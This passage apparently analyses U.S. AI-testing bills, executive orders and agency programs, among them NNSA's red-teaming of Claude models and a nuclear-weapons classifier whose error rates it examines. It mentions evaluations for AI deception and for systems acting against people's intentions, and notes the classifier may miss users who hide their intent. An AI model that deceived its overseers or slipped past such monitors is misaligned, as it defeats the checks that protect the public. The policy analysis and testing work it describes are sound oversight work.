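The Senate did not vote on the bill before the Congress ended about two and a half weeks later.

### The 2025 version

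On May 7, 2025, Luján reintroduced the bill as S. 1633, with Blackburn, Durbin, Risch and Welch. Thune, who had become Senate majority leader, was not a sponsor this time. The U.S. Senate's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025) changes the pilot's purpose to finding out whether NIST can use testbeds to develop measurement standards for AI systems that federal agencies use. A measurement standard is an agreed way to test and score a system, so that different testers get comparable results.

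NIST leads the pilot alone, in coordination with the Energy Department. The steps are:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretaries of Commerce and Energy sign a memorandum that gives NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's resources.
2. Within 90 days of the signing, the Commerce Secretary sets up an Artificial Intelligence Testing Working Group.
3. Within a year of its creation, the group writes a strategy for developing the standards, and the Commerce Department publishes it.
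4. Within two years of enactment, NIST develops testbeds that follow the strategy.
5. Within 180 days of completing the first demonstration and set of standards, NIST reports to Congress on the results and on any money or staff it needs to continue.

If every step took the full time these deadlines allow, the group would finish its strategy 635 days after enactment. NIST would then have 95 days, until the day-730 deadline, to build testbeds that follow the strategy. In practice, it would have to start building before the group finished or miss the deadline.

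The working group would have more influence than its advisory title suggests, because NIST must follow its strategy. It has at most ten members, with three from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and NIST and up to seven from companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran cannot serve. The strategy has to identify needed standards for a system's reliability, performance, capability, interpretability, security, privacy and data bias, and for the limits of its proper use. The group also decides which AI systems the standards should cover first. Representatives of AI companies could therefore help decide which products the government measures and on what scale. NIST needs their expertise because the companies know their systems best, but the bill has no rule on conflicts of interest.

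The Energy Department's commitment became weaker in 2025. The 2023 and 2024 texts required the memorandum to guarantee whatever access to the department was necessary, while the 2025 text lets the Secretary of Energy determine what is necessary. A Secretary who wanted to keep the laboratories' supercomputers for other work could comply by offering very little. The two departments must reassess the memorandum every two years.

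The 2025 bill has no classified testbed. The sponsors also changed the definition of a testbed to require "transparent" testing, and people from government, industry and universities are to review the results. Those terms would make it hard to test a model for nuclear risks in secret. However, the bill leaves NIST's existing subsection on testbeds in place, and the pilot has no end date.

The bill's text shrank more than its sponsors' claims for it. In *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025), Senator Jim Risch's office quotes him as saying that the laboratories would establish safeguards to prevent misuse, almost exactly what he said in 2023, but the 2025 bill contains no program on misuse. Senator Dick Durbin's office (2025) made the more modest claim that the pilot would lay the groundwork for broader national standards on evaluating AI.

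### Which commercial models the pilot would reach

Federal agencies buy much of their AI from private companies, so a bill about government systems can cover commercial products. For example, if the Social Security Administration used a commercial chatbot to summarize disability claims, the 2025 bill would let NIST examine how often the summaries are wrong, whether the system leaks applicants' data and whether it treats some groups of applicants worse than others. If the chatbot ran on a frontier model, NIST would mostly learn how that model performs at this one job.

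The bill does not require the vendor to help. NIST would get the system as the agency has it, with refusal training and filters in place, unless the agency's contract provided more access. That is little better than a customer's access, and NIST could learn almost nothing from it about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The list of standards that the working group must consider includes "capability", so the group could propose tests of dangerous abilities, but the vendor could decline to supply a version without safeguards.

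The pilot does not cover companies that sell to no agency, and a company that does sell to one might still keep its newest model out. The main provision covers systems "used by" agencies, which excludes a model that its developer has not released, although the provision on testbeds refers to systems "to be used by" agencies. The Commerce Committee's 2024 text was clearer because it expressly covered systems that an agency was evaluating for future use, which could have included an unreleased model that a developer wanted an agency to try.

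The pilot could eventually have more effect than its terms suggest. If NIST published a respected way to score AI systems, agencies could require a minimum score in their contracts, which would give vendors a commercial reason to take the test. The bill doesn't tell agencies to do this, but the White House or the agencies themselves could later make the test compulsory for their suppliers.

*TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), a page on the bill tracker PolicySoup, still showed the bill in the Commerce Committee in June 2026, with no votes.

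### The Department of Energy AI Act and FASST

Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced the Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) on July 10, 2024. Manchin, by then an independent, chaired the Senate Energy Committee. In Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024), he argued that the country had to act before its adversaries did and that the laboratories were ready. Murkowski's office also argued, in *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), that AI could speed up permits for energy and mineral projects. Testing other developers' models was a small part of the sponsors' case.

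The bill's main program, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), was one the department already wanted. Six days after the senators introduced the bill, the department published its own roadmap for FASST. The department wanted its 17 laboratories to work with universities and companies to build the world's most powerful integrated AI systems for science, energy and national security, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *A New Frontier to Solidify Domestic Leadership with Safe, Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

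The introduced bill would have the Secretary set up FASST within 180 days. The program's four components would be collecting and sharing data for training AI, building computers for it, developing safe and trustworthy models, and adapting models to problems in science, energy and national security. The Secretary would choose at least eight laboratories, or groups within them, by competition to run AI research and development centers. The centers were meant to speed up the use of AI, demonstrate it on difficult problems and keep the country's competitive lead. None of the centers would be assigned to test companies' models.

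The most important provision for testing was the AI Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Program. The Secretary of Energy would run "a comprehensive program" to evaluate and reduce the safety and security risks of AI systems, in consultation with the Secretaries of Homeland Security, Defense and Commerce and the heads of national intelligence and the National Security Agency. The only specific product required was a taxonomy, or organized list, of risks. It had to cover nuclear weapons information, classified text, malware, deception, chemical and biological threats, threats to critical infrastructure, damage to public trust, and systems that act on their own against people's intentions.

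This would have improved the department's legal position considerably. A laboratory that wanted to test a model's hacking skills could have relied on a program whose list of risks included malware, without first finding private facilities inadequate. The program covered "artificial intelligence systems", not just the department's own, although it had to be consistent with the department's missions. The senators also defined the department as including NNSA, which the 2020 law leaves out of its list of offices, but that would not have changed the statutory limits on how the Secretary directs the weapons laboratories.

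The bill did much less about access. It required the Secretary to "seek to establish partnerships" with companies and protect whatever they shared in line with applicable laws, which added no protection to what a CRADA already gives. The Secretary also had to develop tools for the safe use of AI that agencies and companies could readily apply, so that developers would release open-science models responsibly. Companies did not have to use these tools. The bill set no schedule of tests, required no test set and did not oblige developers to submit a model or tell the department that one existed.

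The bill's definitions would have caused trouble in any law that imposed duties. "Frontier AI" meant the unexplored leading edge of research, including models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that description fits no existing model. The definition also covered any model with more than a trillion parameters, or individual weights, but developers often keep parameter counts secret. The vagueness did no harm because nothing in the bill depended on whether a particular company's model was frontier AI.

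### How the Energy Committee rewrote the bill

The introduced bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. AIP's *Week of July 15, 2024* (2024), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, put the total at $12 billion. The yearly amount was about nine times the $262 million Congress had authorized for the department's AI research in fiscal 2025. Each center would receive at least $30 million a year, so eight centers would take at least $240 million, a tenth of the yearly amount. At least another tenth would go to education and training, but the bill set no minimum for the risk program.

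The committee removed the $2.4 billion. It approved a replacement text on November 19, 2024, and Manchin reported it to the Senate two days later. The version on the committee's site, an amendment that Manchin and Murkowski proposed, authorizes no money for the AI program and sets no minimum for the centers. The only funding the bill still authorizes is for vetting foreign visitors to the laboratories. It covers "such sums as may be necessary" for fiscal years 2024 through 2032, the first of which had already ended by the time the committee acted.

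Under the committee's version, the Secretary still had to set up FASST, open at least eight centers and hire and train at least 500 researchers, presumably with money from other programs. A new clause directed the Secretary to consider using existing public and private resources. Congress could still have appropriated money for FASST, since an appropriation does not depend on an authorized dollar figure, but removing the figure took away the clearest statement of how large the sponsors meant the program to be.

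The other changes affected testing less. The committee added two risks to the taxonomy: a system's vulnerability to data theft by hackers, and any emerging risk the Secretary identified. It extended the department's early-stage AI testbeds to technologies closer to practical use. It also required that at least one center work on applied energy, as far as practicable, and asked the Secretary to consider geographic spread when choosing laboratories.

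The committee filed no written report, so it gave no official explanation for removing the money. It probably removed the money to reduce the bill's cost, or in the hope that a cheaper bill would be easier to attach to a larger one in the last weeks of the Congress. The Senate took no further action after the bill reached its calendar on November 21.

### The House companion

Representatives Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced H.R. 9671 on September 18, 2024. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would rewrite the department's 2020 AI research program, while the Senate bill would create a new program consistent with it. The House bill would authorize $300 million a year for fiscal 2025 through 2030, or $1.8 billion in all. The yearly amount is one-eighth of the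 figure in the Senate bill as introduced and a modest increase on the 2020 program.

The House bill required at least one testbed, which would examine hardware and algorithms that reduce AI's electricity use. The Secretary would develop a taxonomy of AI risks, as in the Senate bill, and fund research on the safety and robustness of AI, as the 2020 law already requires. The bill did not create a comprehensive program to evaluate risks or add NNSA to the list of participating offices. A laboratory that wanted to test a commercial model would have had to rely on the bill's clauses about safety research and cooperative projects with industry, which would have left it only slightly better off than under existing law.

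The House Science Committee approved an amended version on September 25, one week after its introduction. Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) reported that the bill would authorize FASST, although the introduced text never uses that name. According to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the committee acted by voice vote, and the full House took no further action.

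### Two committees, two lead agencies

The two Senate bills overlapped but put different agencies in charge, largely because of the Senate's committee system. Luján's 2023 bill amended NIST's statute, so it went to the Commerce Committee. It put NIST in charge and had the Energy Department provide its laboratories. Manchin's bill concerned the Energy Department and went to the committee he chaired. It put the Secretary of Energy in charge, made the Secretary of Commerce one of five officials to consult, and gave NIST no role by name.

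| | TEST AI Act (2025 text) | Department of Energy AI Act (committee text) | H.R. 9671 (as introduced) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who leads | NIST, in coordination with the Energy Department | The Secretary of Energy | The Secretary of Energy |
| What gets tested | AI systems that federal agencies use | New AI technologies in general, and risks relevant to the department's missions | Mainly the energy use of AI hardware and algorithms |
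| Access to private models | Through an agency that uses the model | Partnerships that companies may join | Partnerships that companies may join |
| Classified work | None mentioned; the 2023 and 2024 texts allowed a classified testbed | Classified computers and data platforms | Classified computers and data platforms |
| Money | None authorized | None for the AI program; the introduced text had $2.4 billion a year for five years | $300 million a year for six years |
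| Fate | In the Commerce Committee, June 2026 | Died January 2025 without a Senate vote | Died January 2025 without a House vote |

The split created a funding problem for the TEST AI Act. The bill gives NIST the task but gives neither agency any money, and no version settles who pays the laboratories. Under the ordinary rules, an agency that hires a laboratory pays the full cost. The memorandum might set other terms, but the Energy Department would then be paying for another department's work. That may be why the 2025 text lets the Secretary of Energy decide the extent of access.

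Neither Senate bill went to the Armed Services Committee, which writes the authorizing law for NNSA, the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories. The 2023 and 2024 texts do not mention NNSA, although they allowed a classified testbed that would deal with weapons of mass destruction, work that would almost have to take place at a weapons laboratory. The Energy Secretary would have had to arrange that work through NNSA's administrator.

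The Commerce and Energy committees may have worked together in late 2024, since both added nearly the same rules to their bills on citizens of China, Russia and other countries of concern who ask to visit the laboratories or work there. According to findings in the Energy Committee's version, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. That number would matter to a company thinking of sending an unreleased model to a laboratory. Under both bills, the department's counterintelligence office would only give advice. A laboratory could let a visitor in against that advice, and the department would report the number of such cases to Congress every quarter.

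The House Science Committee handles both NIST and the nonmilitary energy laboratories, and H.R. 9671 went to that committee alone. The bill's sponsors could therefore connect NIST and the Energy Department without negotiating with another committee. The bill required the Secretary to consult NIST's director when writing the risk taxonomy and to follow NIST's framework for managing AI risk. It left out NNSA, probably because NNSA was outside the committee's usual jurisdiction.

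### Cost, duplication and the department's own models

In its *Statement in Support of the Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the Energy Sciences Coalition urged Congress to pass the Manchin-Murkowski bill quickly because it gave the department a central role in AI research. The coalition represents scientists and engineers at universities, companies and national laboratories, many of whom stood to receive the bill's funding. MeriTalk's *New Senate Bill Aims to Advance AI at Energy Dept* quotes Manchin as saying that the bill would use laboratory test facilities the department already had.

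The most obvious objection is cost, and both committees seem to have responded to it. The Energy Committee dropped its authorization of funds, the House sponsors asked for an eighth as much per year, and the TEST AI Act never specified an amount. Without its own money, a new AI testing program would have to compete for funds with established work at NIST and the laboratories. Companies deciding whether to cooperate would also want to know that the testers would still be there the following year.

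Duplication is a stronger objection to the TEST AI Act than to the Energy Department bill. NIST had an AI Safety Institute by 2024, and a separate Commerce Committee bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), would have put it into law and created AI testbeds with the national laboratories. Cantwell and six other senators, including Luján and Blackburn, led that bill, according to a release on Public (2024). The Lobby News' *S. 4178* (2024) records that Cantwell reported it on December 18, 2024, one day after she reported the TEST AI Act. The committee had therefore approved two sets of testbeds with the same laboratories. S. 4178 also expired when the Congress ended.

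The 2025 TEST AI Act does not mention the institute, which was already evaluating frontier models under agreements with their developers. PolicySoup's summary of the bill, which software appears to have written, lists overlap with existing programs and lack of funding among the reasons the bill could stall. The bill's text supports both points. The sponsors could answer that the institute tests frontier models, while their pilot would develop standards for systems that agencies use, from chatbots to fraud detectors. That difference is real, but it means the TEST AI Act is no longer mainly about frontier models.

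Another concern is that FASST would have the same Secretary promote AI and evaluate its dangers. The department would build powerful models of its own, look for companies to work with and encourage the use of AI across its missions. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it had a similar dual role, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

The comparison has limits, because the department would not have regulated anyone under these bills, and no release, contract or fine would have depended on its evaluations. Building models also gives a laboratory skills it needs to test them. A company might worry more that its tester was also a possible competitor or a partner of its rivals, and the instruction to protect information under applicable laws would have done little to reassure it. The conflict would be far more serious if the department's findings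 could stop a release, a possibility that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later raised with a bill to make testing a condition of deployment.

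## 2023 to 2025: nuclear testing of commercial models by executive order and agreement

While these bills were in committee, the Energy Department started testing AI models from Anthropic, the private company that develops Claude. Anthropic agreed to the tests, and President Joe Biden directed the department to expand such work. The department did not need a new statute because the Atomic Energy Act already covered research on nuclear weapons questions.

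### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, the same day Senator Luján introduced the first TEST AI Act. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to plan the department's AI evaluation tools and testbeds. The Secretary had to carry out the plan only as far as existing law and funds allowed, since a president cannot create new law or funding by executive order.

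At a minimum, the tools had to measure whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threat. They also had to work on "near-term extrapolations" of current systems, so that they would not go out of date with the next model. The department could do this work only to guard against these threats, and it also had to develop safeguards for models. Biden told the Secretary to consult private AI developers, as appropriate, but did not require them to supply models.

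A separate section of the order did impose duties on companies. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data that had at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build a nuclear weapon. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

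That definition is hard to apply before anyone has tested the model, so the order also set a numerical threshold. Until the Commerce Department chose its own threshold, the reporting rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 11.6 days, though real training runs are slower.

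Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, a company had to report tests it had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The list did not include nuclear weapons. Companies did not have to give the government a model to test.

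### The argument over the Defense Production Act

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, described it as a Cold War law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defense. The legal dispute was over whether safety reports on commercial AI serve that purpose.

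The order cited the act without naming a section. The most natural basis is the act's information provision, which lets the president require reports and inspect records and property when needed to administer the act. Commerce had long used this power to survey defense suppliers. Biden's stated aim was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense. On this view, the government needs to know whether a model that defense agencies may later rely on works safely and whether a foreign spy could steal it.

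The objection is that the government was not buying, financing or rationing these models. The act's information provision supports its other functions, so a court could ask which of them the reports were for. The reporting duty depended on the size of the training run, so it applied even to a company that sold nothing to the military. If the government can require safety reports on any product that defense agencies might one day use, the act could reach almost any industry.

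As in the Exxon case, the main question is whether the demand serves a function that Congress assigned. The government had a reasonable case for requesting information from a few known developers, because such a request is similar to the older surveys. An order to submit a model for testing would have been much harder to defend. The power to inspect "property", read literally, might cover model weights, but Biden did not try to use it that way.

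No court settled the question before President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking document as Executive Order 14148. The revocation ended the reporting duty that Biden's order had created.

The Defense Production Act does not depend on any executive order, but most of its powers, including the information provision, are temporary. Under the law in force in 2023, they would lapse on September 30, 2025 unless Congress extended them. A president who wanted to bring back the reports would need both a new order and an extension still in effect. The June 2026 order on frontier models asks for voluntary cooperation instead and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, does not require formal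 licensing.

### How Commerce and Energy divided the testing

Luján's 2023 bill would have required the Commerce and Energy departments to sign a memorandum on sharing the laboratories. They signed one in 2024, although the bill had not become law. Both NNSA's administrator and the Energy Department's under secretary for science signed the department's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST, so it covers the weapons laboratories too.

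Under the memorandum, the Energy Department leads both classified and unclassified evaluations of nuclear and radiological threats. It also tests for chemical and biological threats, work it shares with Commerce. Commerce leads unclassified evaluations on several other subjects, including cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. It also leads negotiations with companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments, so a nuclear tester at Livermore could test a model that Commerce had obtained.

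The Energy Department cited section 646 of its 1977 founding act as its authority to sign the memorandum. That section gives the department a general power to make contracts and does not mention AI. The memorandum adds no legal power over companies and creates no binding obligations, even between the two departments. Each department pays its own costs and can leave with 30 days' notice. Otherwise the memorandum expires after five years.

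Before the departments exchange a company's proprietary information, their lawyers must negotiate any further agreement needed to protect it. The Energy Department also promised its "best effort" to meet Commerce's requests for supercomputers and cloud testbeds.

### The October 2024 national security memorandum

President Biden gave the Energy Department more specific instructions in a national security memorandum on October 24, 2024. He made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that wanted voluntary testing of their models before or after release, but he assigned testing for nuclear risk to the Energy Department, which was to act mainly through NNSA.

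| Deadline | Task for the Energy Department |
| --- | --- |
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | Seek to develop the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA receiving it |
| May 22, 2025 (210 days) | With Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute, plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats |
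| July 21, 2025 (270 days) | Set up a pilot project that can run those classified tests |
| July 21, 2025, then every year | Send the president findings and any recommended corrective action on nuclear and radiological risk |

The nuclear testers needed computers that could handle Restricted Data, regularly updated automated tests, and an interface through which experts could question a model themselves. They had to test a model as the company supplied it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning it to bring out more of its abilities.

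NNSA also had to develop the "technical and legal tooling" to move private companies' models into its facilities quickly and securely. This instruction addressed custody of the models, which the research statutes do not settle.

The 30-day limit on the first evaluation began only when a company supplied NNSA with a model at the right classification level. Supplying one was voluntary and carried a risk, because the yearly report had to recommend any action needed to keep Restricted Data from leaking. A test could therefore lead officials to tell the president that the company had a problem under the Atomic Energy Act.

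Every deadline in the table fell after Trump took office. In the order revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which ones to rescind. AGORA, a public tracker of AI laws, lists the memorandum as enacted in its entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* and the 2023 order as defunct in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. On a web page it updated in May 2026, the Department of Energy still attributed its AI safety work partly to "National Security Memoranda", which it did not name.

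The memorandum is therefore probably still formally in force, but the evidence is weak. A president can replace a memorandum like this without publishing the replacement, and an agency can stop following one that the White House no longer cares about. The memorandum's continued listing also does not show that NNSA met any of the deadlines.

### The TRAINS taskforce

On November 20, 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to carry out the memorandum's approach. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten national laboratories among the first members: the three weapons laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia), Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. The other members came from the departments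 of Defense and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

The members agreed to develop new tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises, with the institute as chair. Joint testing is useful because one model can pose several kinds of danger. Los Alamos can judge an answer about plutonium, and the National Security Agency, which joined as part of the Defense Department, can judge whether malware would work. A company could also deal with one government contact instead of negotiating with each agency.

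The announcement included no budget, schedule or commitment to publish results. TRAINS continued under the new administration, and CAISI was still using it to test companies' models in 2026. But no statute establishes it, and its members have only the powers their agencies already had.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024, months before it signed the memorandum with Commerce and before the White House issued its directive. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), experts first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it for harmful purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had introduced that June, in a pilot planned to run through February 2025.

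The testers used the model in a top secret environment, and Anthropic drew on its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services for the project. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. Running the model there partly solved the problem that test questions could themselves be secret. However, Top Secret is a classification level and Restricted Data is a legal category, and approval for one does not automatically include the other. In its account of the work, Anthropic did not say whether the testers used Restricted Data or what kind of contract the two sides had signed.

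That account also includes no results from the red-teaming, such as the number of questions asked, a comparison of the two models, or an assessment of how much either one could have helped someone build a weapon. The figures Anthropic did publish concern a tool that came out of the project.

### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA and the national laboratories to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect conversations that suggest someone is trying to develop a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that AI companies have trouble telling researchers from would-be bomb builders because both can ask a chatbot similar questions.

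The two sides built it in steps:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year in a secure environment.
2. NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
3. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
4. Using sample prompts from NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
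5. NNSA checked the classifier's labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the test.

The artificial prompts let Anthropic keep its users' conversations private and NNSA keep its secrets. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reported that there were more than 300 prompts. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

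The classifier made no errors on harmless prompts, so its 3.8 percent overall error rate came entirely from the 5.2 percent of weapons prompts it missed. Weapons prompts therefore made up about 73 percent of the set (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). In a set of 300 prompts, that would be about 220 weapons prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.964^80 ≈ 0.05). Almost all real users' conversations are also harmless. If one conversation in 100,000 were a real attempt to get weapons help and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, then in a million conversations it would catch nine or ten real attempts and raise about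 1,000 false alarms.

The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic used it on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used another tool that reviews several flagged conversations together, and it correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier is probably more useful for choosing conversations to review than for blocking users automatically.

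Anthropic also reported that the classifier had caught harmful prompts in real use. Its example was prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who were running routine tests and did not know the classifier was on. This is a fair check that the classifier works on prompts its builders did not write for it, but it does not show how well the classifier detects people who want a weapon and try to hide their intent. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

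The figures also don't measure how dangerous Claude is, since a filter can work well or badly regardless of how much the model knows about weapons. Lawmakers who want to know whether a model can help build a bomb would need the red-teaming results, which remain secret.

Anthropic planned to share its method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA if they chose to.

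In July 2024 Los Alamos also announced a biology project with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to measure how well GPT-4o could help experts and novices carry out harmless laboratory procedures and fix their mistakes. The procedures stood in for work that could be dangerous. This kind of study compares how people perform with and without a model's help, so it takes more time and laboratory space than red-teaming, in which testers judge only the model's answers.

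### STAISYS and the power grid

The department has also built testbeds for the narrower purpose of finding out whether AI is safe to use in the energy system. Sandia runs one such project, Scaled Testing for AI Systems (STAISYS). ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal agencies, reported that Sandia tests AI technologies in simulated critical energy infrastructure. The simulation includes both the physical equipment and the computer network, so testers can see how an AI system performs in realistic conditions and during a cyberattack without endangering a real power plant.

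The department funds STAISYS and three other Sandia-led projects through AI-FORTS, a program its cybersecurity office launched in 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes the program's mission as reducing exposure to AI-enabled threats through "systematic evaluation" and other measures. The department included AI-FORTS in its budget request for fiscal 2027.

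Sandia could start this work without a new law because protecting the energy system from attack is already the department's job. The department's own program funds the work, so Sandia does not need a company to order and pay for each test, as it would in a strategic partnership project.

Lawrence Livermore has built two related testbeds for the same office. According to the Department of Energy, users of the first, Mjölnir, upload their own models and attack them to learn how likely the models are to misbehave or leak sensitive data. Users can then compare models directly, which could help a utility choose one. *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes Mjölnir's successor, Stormbreaker, which extends the testing to language models and to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

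These projects are closer to the TEST AI Act's idea of checking AI for particular uses than to testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. A utility needs to know whether a model will misread a sensor or follow a hacker's instructions, while NNSA needs to know what a hostile user could learn from the model.

The Energy Department's use of the word "testbed" can also mislead. Its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* explains that the department deploys several types of computer system so that researchers can compare their speed and energy efficiency. Counting all of these as AI testbeds would exaggerate the laboratories' capacity to test models' safety.

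### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders cannot learn from Anthropic's account what NNSA's experts found in red-teaming or whether the company changed Claude as a result. They also cannot see the list of warning signs behind the classifier. Even if NNSA sends the president the yearly report that Biden ordered, the public could not read its classified findings or check whether the White House acted on them.

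Jake Taylor, a former White House science official who set up CAISI at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, objects to secrecy in testing more generally. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that developers' systems need consistent checks against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Public tests let other researchers find errors and companies see what they have to fix. This is a strong argument for most dangers, though publishing every question would let developers train their models to pass.

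A nuclear test cannot fully meet Taylor's standard, because its answer key is weapons information. NNSA could still publish more without revealing any of that information, including how many questions it asked, what access it had, whether it fine-tuned the model, and whether the model helped more than an internet search would. A second weapons laboratory could also repeat the test in secret to check the conclusion. Without at least these steps, Congress would have little basis for making the test's results legally binding.

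### What could end the testing

NNSA needed Anthropic's consent to test Claude. It can download and test an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, without permission. For a model that a company keeps on its own servers, it needs the company to provide a copy or special access. A developer that expects a bad result can decline, so voluntary testing tends to cover the more cooperative companies.

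Presidential direction is just as easy to withdraw, as Trump showed by revoking the 2023 order. An NNSA official might continue the tests under the Atomic Energy Act without White House instruction, but would have to take the staff and money from other work.

Relations between a company and the government can also break down over something unrelated to nuclear risk. FedScoop's 2026 article *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* refers to a clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon that led to a government-wide ban on the company. The apparent cause was a demand that the government be free to use the company's technology for any lawful purpose. A ban on using Anthropic's products would not necessarily stop NNSA from testing them, but no statute required NNSA to test the next version of Claude or Anthropic to supply it.

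## 2024 to early 2026: bills that would make testing a condition of release

NNSA tested Claude only because Anthropic allowed it. From December 2024, some senators proposed requiring developers to allow testing before they release a new frontier model. A bill from Mitt Romney and four colleagues (S. 5616) would have let the Commerce Department forbid a release. A bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (S. 2938) would require developers to submit to testing at the Energy Department, but not to pass the tests. Marsha Blackburn then copied their testing program into a much larger draft bill.

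### Romney's bill: release approval at the Commerce Department

Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024, with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. In the bill's findings, the sponsors cited testimony from a 2023 hearing that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. The bill died when the 118th Congress ended about two weeks after its introduction.

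The bill covered models that met three conditions: they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; they were either broadly capable general-purpose models or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations; and users in the United States had access to them. The last condition is hard to reconcile with a review before release, when the public has no access. A court would probably interpret the bill to avoid this problem, but a developer's lawyers would certainly raise it.

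The Commerce Department would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a new Under Secretary, whom the Senate would have to confirm. The office would work like this:

1. The Under Secretary designs an evaluation together with eight other agencies, including the Energy Department and NNSA, which the bill lists separately.
2. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model, then notifies the office and sends in the results.
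3. The Under Secretary may open a review, which must end within 90 days. Reviewers score the results against a standard rubric and can demand more material.
4. If the reviewers find chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer has not sufficiently reduced, the Under Secretary may forbid the release and must explain why.
5. The developer can ask for another review, and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a 90-day limit.

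A developer that lost the first review and then used both remedies, one after the other, could wait about nine months for a final answer (90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90 = 280 days, including the five days the office has to announce each review's result).

The reviewers would judge a model against what a person could do without access to a covered frontier model. This baseline is sensible because a model that only repeats information available in a library adds little danger. The Under Secretary could not require tests for any other kind of risk.

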